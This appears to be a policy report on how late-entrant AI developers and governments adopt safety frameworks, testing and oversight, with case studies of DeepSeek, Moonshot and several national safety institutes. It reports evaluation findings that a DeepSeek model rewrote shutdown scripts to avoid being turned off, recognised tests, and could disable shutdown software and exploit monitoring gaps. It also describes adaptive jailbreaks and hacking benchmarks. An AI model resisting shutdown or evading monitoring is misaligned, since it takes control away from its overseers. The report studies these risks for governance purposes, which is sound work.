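- **Judging threats.** A high score on a biology test does not show how much a model would help someone make a weapon. That takes people who know which steps in making one are difficult, and some of what they know is secret.
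- **Securing weights.** A developer can buy the same encryption as an incumbent and still lose its model to a bribed employee or a badly configured server.
- **Halting a release.** Any company can write down who may stop a launch. The person named then has to recognise a serious warning, and to expect support from colleagues after costing the company money.

The last of these depends more on authority and incentives than on tacit knowledge, so hiring experienced people may not be enough to fix it.

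No direct test of this division exists. Such a test could give an experienced team and a new one the same model and tools, and compare what they find. The followers' grades are consistent with the division, since some followers trail much further on risk assessment than on current harms, but secrecy could produce much the same pattern.

Training recipes are also more complicated than they look, since the same refusal examples reduced reasoning ability far more in one team's model than in another's. A developer can see such a loss in its own scores and try something else. But it gets no such warning from a badly run test for dangerous abilities, because a tester who fails to draw out an ability reports the low score the developer was hoping for.

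Testers are also publishing some of their know-how. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, lists what it looked for in the records of a recent evaluation: signs that the model knew it was being tested, refusals that could be mistaken for inability, and solutions that exploited a flaw in the test. A new team could start from that list. It would still need practice to recognise them in thousands of pages of model output, though AI agents may soon do much of the reading.

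### Whether staff carry the know-how with them

If tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, a follower can acquire it by hiring them. Anthropic is the best example. Former OpenAI staff, some of them well known for their safety work, founded it in 2021. Within three years it had published the first safety framework, ahead of OpenAI, and it now gets the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

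Mistral and xAI also started with experienced people. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and several of xAI's came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies built strong models quickly, and both got an F. Experienced researchers evidently bring knowledge of how to build capable models. Whether they also bring safety practice seems to depend on which people move and what their new employer asks them to do.

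A cap might encourage more researchers to leave incumbents, because they could no longer train larger models there. Firms in the United States and Europe would benefit most. Chinese firms and new state programmes would find it harder to recruit from American companies, and their governments might distrust the recruits. They can hire domestic consultants instead, as several Chinese developers have begun to do. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release.

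### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek has gone further than hiring testers. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. People have described the policy as China's first such policy designed specifically for open weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes self-replication, deception and seeking power (赵, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 2026).

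For each danger, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine whether the model can cause it, whether the model tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that does deceive them.

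DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the best closed models. It assigns a separate level for each danger, so a model that is mediocre overall can still get the highest level for hacking.

| Level | How the model compares, for a given danger | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
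| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

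DeepSeek also promises to turn off the filters that run on its own servers when it tests a model it plans to publish. This is sensible because those filters are not included with the downloaded weights. However, an attacker could go further and fine-tune the model's refusals away.

An ethics committee oversees the policy. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when needed. DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who release them. On paper this arrangement is clearer than xAI's, which gives nobody the authority to decide. But some of the committee's members will want the product released. Liu Xiaojie, who reported on the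 policy for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, doubts whether such voluntary rules will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The incumbents also describe most of their thresholds in words, and a number would be arbitrary if nobody knew how a test score related to real harm. DeepSeek has copied the form of a safety framework, but the framework's quality depends on the skills of the people making the judgements, and those skills are the hardest to copy. Outsiders will have difficulty checking them if the analyses stay private.

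### A moving threshold

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can change even if the danger it poses doesn't. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scored 79 would be at L2, and DeepSeek would need the committee's approval to publish it. If a rival then published the weights of a model that scored 80, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without that approval.

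This makes some sense, because criminals could already download the rival's model. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's evaluators are also supposed to record how much a release adds to the risk, both by itself and together with other models. But if every open-weight developer adopted the same levels, the least careful of them would set the threshold for all the others.

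A compute cap would make this more likely. As followers reached the ceiling, their models would become about as capable as the closed frontier, and the policy would place them at L3, its strictest level. Once a developer released an open-weight model at the ceiling, the strongest open-weight model would be level with the frontier and L2 would disappear. Models at the ceiling would remain at L3, but anything slightly weaker would be at L1. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the reference models on the day the cap began.

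### What Concordia found in DeepSeek's model

On 25 November, a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI released *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. DeepSeek paid for the work at a price agreed in advance. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

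The August model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas Concordia tested, counting biology and chemistry separately. It was also much safer than the April version. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure.

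The August model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases when it ran without guardrails, the filters that a provider adds around a model. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Guardrails therefore reduced this behaviour by about 70 percent, but someone who downloads the model and runs it without a provider's service does not get them.

Neither figure reliably estimates what the model would do in ordinary use. Concordia found that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, and advises caution in interpreting them. The model might have behaved better because it suspected it was being watched, or rewritten the script because it took the situation for a puzzle. Resistance to shutdown also appeared elsewhere. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's finding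 that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

Concordia also attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, and the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. DeepSeek's models evidently still handle harmful requests made openly much better than disguised ones.

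For a late entrant, this is a fairly good example of outside testing. Concordia published unflattering results about a paying client, in a five-author report that covered a wide range of dangers. But Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's online interface, without access to its inner workings, so the results do not show what a hostile user could do by retraining the weights. They also came out three months after the August version, too late to inform a decision about releasing it.

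Under the policy, Concordia's findings would put the August model at L1 for every danger, because stronger open-weight models existed in each area. DeepSeek could therefore have published it without asking the ethics committee, even though the model resisted shutdown in 40 percent of unguarded cases. The policy requires an assessment of tendencies at every level, so a strict evaluator might still have objected. But it reserves its strongest checks for models more capable than others, so those checks can miss a model that behaves badly but isn't unusually capable.

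### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot gave up some of a model's ability for safety by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

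This is real adoption of a published idea, and Moonshot gave up performance that cyber security customers would have paid for. Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the model still gained 48 points on its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering, so Moonshot lost only about a sixth of the improvement.

Hacking is a hard subject to filter, so the small effect doesn't show that Moonshot did the work badly. The more important question is whether a model that scores 81 percent is safe to publish, which no one can learn from a paper on filtering. Someone at Moonshot had to judge how much the remaining ability would help real attackers. The company published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release, so users can now try to restore what it removed.

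Kimi K3.1 Pro still did badly in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, so a company that adopts one safety method does not necessarily adopt the others.

### Earlier Chinese promises

Chinese developers had made safety promises well before DeepSeek's policy. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, be open about what the models could do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed these promises in a commentary the following month, just after DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

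The promises had little visible effect at first. Zhipu AI missed its deadline, and a year after the second set of promises no Chinese company had published a framework. Signing was easy, and neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking it.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia released a more usable guide, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It takes a developer through identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, deciding, reducing the risk and assigning responsibility. A model that crosses a "yellow line" threshold needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, while crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory then applied the framework to a range of Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line.

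ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in version 2.0 of this framework. DeepSeek's four dangers also closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had two templates to copy from, one of them in Chinese, and produced its own policy about 17 months after the first version of the Shanghai framework.

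Concordia helped write the framework and also evaluated DeepSeek's model. Followers may find it efficient to get their know-how from one small organisation, much as American developers have relied on METR and Apollo Research. But if Concordia misjudged a danger, the same mistake could appear in the standard, in a company's policy and in the test of its model. Concordia would also have too few people to serve every Chinese developer at the compute ceiling.

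### How long adoption takes

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and DeepSeek published its policy 39 months later. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's models were about eight months behind the frontier, so the company's lag in safety policy looks nearly five times as long as its lag in capability.

One pair of dates is weak evidence, especially when it compares the first company to publish with one of the last. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, so even the incumbents were up to eight months apart. Naver published only a month after Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI (with a draft) followed in February 2025, just in time for the summit deadline they and other companies had agreed to in Seoul. DeepSeek had made no such agreement, so its late date may reflect the lack of a deadline more than any difficulty in writing a policy.

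| Practice | Earlier developer | Later developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Naver, June 2024 | 9 months |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Meta and xAI, February 2025 | 17 months |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | DeepSeek, December 2026 | 39 months |
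| Published outside test of whether a model could replicate itself | OpenAI, March 2023 | DeepSeek, November 2026 | At most 44 months |

The lag also depends on the choice of document. It is 15 months from Anthropic's framework to the industry commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024, but those commitments were much vaguer than a framework, so this figure understates the lag. The 39-month figure may overstate it, because DeepSeek could have followed similar rules internally before it published any.

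The two lags also measure different things. CAISI estimated capability from many tests of a working model, whereas a publication date shows only when a company released a text. Anthropic had tested and revised its framework for three years by the time DeepSeek published one. A fairer comparison would be based on how long after the incumbents a follower could find the same dangerous ability in the same model, and on whether it would then stop the release. DeepSeek's policy was two days old on 5 December 2026 and had not yet been tested on any model.

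## Whether new AI states could oversee their developers

DeepSeek's own evaluators and committee will decide whether its models satisfy its policy. To check their work, a government needs regulatory capacity: the legal power to demand information, staff who can assess it, computing power and secure access for running tests, and the authority to stop a training run or a release.

Each of the four parts of a state's oversight capacity is of little use without the others. Officials who can demand a safety report but can't read it critically will accept whatever the developer wrote. Suppose a developer is about to release a dangerous model and each part works four times in five. If the parts fail independently, the state stops the release 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A state with three parts that work nine times in ten and one that works one time in ten would stop it only 7 percent of the time.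 Perfecting the three good parts would raise that to 10 percent, while doubling the reliability of the bad part would raise it to 15 percent. A new AI state's oversight therefore depends more on its weakest part than on its average strength.

### Testers in Britain, developers in America

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of attacks. The testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

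The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, so companies decide what it can see. So far they have mostly given it access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. But The New York Times also reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute itself mentions "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their safety work with the institute but not their training methods.

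The United States has much more at stake, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company are all American. Its testing body, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding, compares that with $1.85 billion for CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's share is about half a percent. A government loan has added some money, but IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that even a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million a year.

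Some members of Congress want to spend more on the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026 to put the centre into law. According to FedScoop, Obernolte also proposed raising its funding to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the centre would need. The bill is cautious about legal powers, and the text published by the House Science Committee (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary study what additional authority the centre should have.

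The centre has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, though others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

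American testing before release rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies write a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to its first outside users. The director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

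A developer can refuse, because the order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or advance approval, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). California has gone further than the federal government with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

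Britain and the United States have the world's oldest AI safety institutes, and neither institute can order a developer to do anything. A late entrant's government would need to do little to match their legal powers, but matching the British institute's staff would be harder. The institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. The British government can draw on former OpenAI and Google employees and on its own intelligence agencies. A state whose first serious AI developer is two years old has few such people, and that developer will be trying to hire them too.

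More late entrants would mean more models to test. Testing thirty models in roughly 29 months works out to about a dozen a year. If ten developers reached the compute cap and each released a model every quarter, there would be 40 to test each year. Staff need not grow in proportion, because AI agents may take over much of the routine work and many releases differ little from the previous version. But a single institute the size of Britain's could not give all ten developers the attention it now gives to a few.

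### China's powers over public services

China has stronger legal powers over AI releases than the United States or Britain. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can suspend a service that breaks the rules. By the end of March 2025 the national regulator had registered 346 services.

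The assessment mainly covers the content of a model's answers. Under the accompanying standard, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, including those still in training or used only by the developer's staff.

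ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, who notes that the country's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, does run wider tests. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT did not publicly name most of the models, so customers could not use the results to avoid the two rated high risk. For the 2026 round it invited companies to register their models, which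 lets a developer that expects a bad result stay out. It scheduled the tests for June and July and promised certificates.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. Because the work is spread over many bodies, there is no single staff or budget figure to compare with the British institute's.

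The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable of these testers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues attribute its skill to its experience training large models in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the main Chinese AI conference. An evaluator who has built such a model knows how to examine its intermediate versions and internal activity, and can recognise when a benchmark has leaked into the training data. But building models also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it would judge. Graylin and colleagues see little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect whether regulators approve the model.

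Reportedly, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and local governments want shares in AI start-ups. A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it halts a release. But it also has a shareholder's access to information, which could help an inspector who was determined to investigate.

Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls make them less safe, because a company short of computing power will cut testing first. This may be partly true, but developers decide how to divide the chips they have, and testing a finished model takes far less computation than training it. They also have an obvious interest in cheaper chips.

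According to Graylin, Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information control, and companies give little priority to loss of control. Triolo was more encouraged. He found that the research institutes had moved well beyond content moderation in the past year, and President Xi Jinping had spoken about AI safety in terms that a leading safety researcher said he could have written himself. Both accounts could be true if the researchers have changed their minds but the officials with legal powers have not yet done so.

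### Governments that fund the models they regulate

South Korea has moved quickly on both AI development and AI law. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model, and gave them chips and data. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks, and lets the ministry investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop or correct them.

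The penalties are very small. Under the act as passed, a company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. At the rental price assumed earlier, $20,000 would pay for about nine minutes of a three-month training run on 32,000 chips at a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. Reputation probably matters more than the fine to a large Korean company that depends on government contracts.

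South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute. It planned to have about 30 staff, less than a third as many as its British counterpart, although South Korea has several serious developers. The ministry that oversees the Safety Institute also runs the national model programme. If the Safety Institute found a serious danger in the winning model, officials would have to delay a project they had chosen and paid for.

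India has a national AI plan that spends very little on safety. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion. Of this, 44 percent goes to computing power and 0.2 percent, or about $2.5 million over five years, goes to "Safe and Trusted AI." Singer and colleagues note that India's safety institute, much like China's, is a coalition of existing institutions. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures for the time being.

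When Abu Dhabi set up a council for AI policy in January 2024, it appointed as chairman Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, the United Arab Emirates' leading AI company. He has enough influence to enforce G42's safety framework immediately if he chose to, but an inspector who disagreed with him would have nobody to appeal to.

| Jurisdiction | Power to demand information | Staff and money for testing | Access to models | Authority to stop |
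|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None held by the institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Before release, if the company agrees | None held by the institute |
| United States (federal) | None under the 2026 order | $10 million a year | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None under the 2026 order |
| China | Yes, for public services | Spread over several bodies, with no single figure | Mostly by registration or contract | Can suspend a public service |
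| South Korea | Yes | About 30 staff planned | Mostly by cooperation | Can order a company to stop, with fines of up to $20,000 |
| India | Existing general laws | About $2.5 million over five years | Mostly by cooperation | Existing general laws |
| European Union | Yes, since August 2026 | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | Can demand access, since August 2026 | Can take a model off the market |

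Part of the problem for a new AI state would be that oversight could cost far more than training a model. At the May 2026 exchange rate, the British institute costs about $88 million a year, roughly 30 times the $2.8 million rent for a training run at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A government could easily afford a national model at that ceiling but balk at paying so much more every year to oversee it.

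### Whether European law is enough

The European Union comes closest to having all four parts, but its leading developer, Mistral, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Given the dates of the EU's rules and the index, this ranking doesn't show that law achieves nothing.

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, describes how the EU's AI Act took effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, so Mistral's grade covers a period when the company had legal duties that could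 not yet be enforced.

Two other facts weaken the case against the law. The AI Act applies to any company that supplies the European market, so it covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Mistral and cannot explain why their scores differ so much. The index also rewards publication, whereas under the Act's code of practice, developers send most of their safety documents privately to the AI Office. Mistral, which signed the code in 2025, could in principle satisfy the regulator and still get an F on the index.

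During the year without enforcement, Mistral knew its duties and when the fines would start, but it did not produce a public safety framework. Either the law did not require one for its models or the company saw no need to hurry. Unenforced duties did not make Mistral's safety practice resemble that of the incumbents, which suggests that a treaty obliging new AI states to pass a similar law would accomplish little by itself.

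The Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so €15 million is the maximum fine for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The law is therefore proportionally harsher on small developers, since a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15 percent of it, compared with 3 percent for an incumbent.

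The duties these powers enforce also cover several of the dangers that worry treaty drafters. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyber security, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

The Commission has a small staff for the powers it holds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, about a third the size of the British technical staff. The unit covers a market of 27 countries where nearly every major developer sells. National regulators can't easily make up the difference. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

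Brando Benifei, who steered the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from "a corporate blog post" that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That happened in July, before the Act's enforcement powers took effect. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the easiest way for a staff of 36 to learn what is happening inside a dozen companies.

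The Commission's powers also begin rather late in a model's life. It can keep a model off the European market or withdraw it, but the Act gives it no express power to halt a training run. If a model escaped while only its developer's staff were using it, withdrawing it from sale would not help.

Today's laws reserve their strictest duties for larger models than a low compute cap would permit. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law and the safety duties in South Korea's start at 10^26. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, no newly trained model would reach any of these thresholds. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would have to examine each model and justify the decision. A treaty that set such a cap would also need to lower the thresholds, or late entrants could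 train the world's most powerful new models without being subject to the main safety provisions of any of these laws.

### Borrowing another country's testers

A state that lacks testers might rely on someone else's. Institutions do spread through such outside help. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to advise its government, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. Tests can also be used across borders, as an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026.

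Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment that covered only the model's hacking ability. CAISI, the American institute, says the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run, though they still completed two substantial ones.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

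The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British institute had also used on GLM-5.2.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the assessment doesn't establish how reliable Kimi K3 is as an attacker. A patient attacker may not need reliability, because at a rate of 10 percent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, and the testers gave the model its first foothold. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if told to.

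The institutes had to have the American models' safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

This took a week, and the computing probably cost little. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $15,000 even at $15 per million, the list price assumed earlier for Claude Sonnet 4's output. The expensive part was building the simulated network and training people to interpret the results, which Britain had already paid for. A small state could benefit greatly from an arrangement like this.

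It couldn't get control over the developer. The results came out four days before the planned release of the weights, and neither institute could make Moonshot wait. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports. That may have been reasonable, since stronger closed models were already on sale. But only the Chinese authorities could have ordered a delay, and their rules focus on content.

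Safety institutes get better access when a developer agrees to it. In late 2024, NIST announced that the British and American institutes had jointly tested models before release, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models came from American companies that had signed agreements with both institutes. A late entrant in a rival country would have to trust the testers with an unreleased model, and might well suspect them of passing what they learned to its competitors.

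A wider group of governments has tried joint testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its first exercise, in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it had been given. They found that small differences in method changed the results.

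A second exercise tested two open-weight models, one of them Mistral's, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and kind of harm, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. A third exercise, in July 2025, gave AI agents tasks involving fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. The organisers said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and drew few conclusions about the models.

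These exercises are useful training for a new institute. Its staff gain tacit knowledge by working beside experienced testers, and those who know Kiswahili or Telugu contribute language expertise that other members lack. But the members mostly chose models whose weights anyone could download or that anyone could pay to use. They did not practise examining an unreleased model or questioning its developer, as a regulator at the compute ceiling would need to do.

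Countries that rely on foreign expertise also depend on what others are willing to share. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain governments and companies, and the American centre has decided to stop publishing, so others can no longer see its results. Countries without access to either body's work may turn to China. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues report that China promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. The organisation focuses mostly on expanding AI use and infrastructure, so few of those places may go to people learning to test for dangerous abilities.

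Several Chinese participants at the conference nevertheless said, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others suggested that countries recognise one another's tests and share a vocabulary for reporting incidents. They cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies.

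A new AI state could go further by requiring its developers to admit a foreign testing team before release, and requiring its own officials to suspend the release if the team found a specified danger. Britain could supply the testers and the tests, but only the host government could compel access and stop a release. Pakistan's suspicion of American locks for its nuclear weapons suggests that a proud or frightened government might distrust such an offer, because it would have to let foreigners examine its most valuable model and trust them to report their findings truthfully.

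## How late entrants in aviation and nuclear power became safe

Inexperienced states have joined hazardous industries before, and some now have excellent safety records. *Reputation Collectives*, a paper by Jeffrey Ding and Li accepted for publication in January 2026, examines the most surprising case, China. Many analysts expected serious accidents as China expanded its airlines and nuclear power stations, but both industries have safety records among the best in the world.

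When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to help India improve its aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model. Ding explained why analysts had been pessimistic about China in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research. People usually credit the safe use of dangerous technology to democratic institutions, a free press and campaigners who expose what companies hide. Two of the worst industrial disasters happened at Chernobyl, in an authoritarian state, and at Bhopal, in a developing country, and China was both authoritarian and developing. The same reasoning leads people to expect the worst AI accidents in China.

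### How strong the records are

Chinese airlines used to be dangerous. A crash near Xi'an in 1994 killed 160 people, and two crashes within a month in 2002 killed 241. But after a crash in August 2010 that killed 44, Chinese airlines had no fatal crash until March 2022, when a China Eastern jet went down with 132 people aboard.

Chinese airlines went about 40 million flights without a fatal crash. At one fatal crash per five million flights, roughly the world average for large airliners at the time, they would have had about eight. The chance of having none at that rate was about 1 in 3,000, so Chinese airlines had almost certainly become safer than average.

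The nuclear record is much weaker evidence. China's power reactors had run for about 600 reactor-years by 2025 without a serious accident. But the world has had only three severe accidents at nuclear power stations (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, reactors would have a 91 percent chance of running for 600 reactor-years without one, and reactors ten times as dangerous would still have a 41 percent chance.

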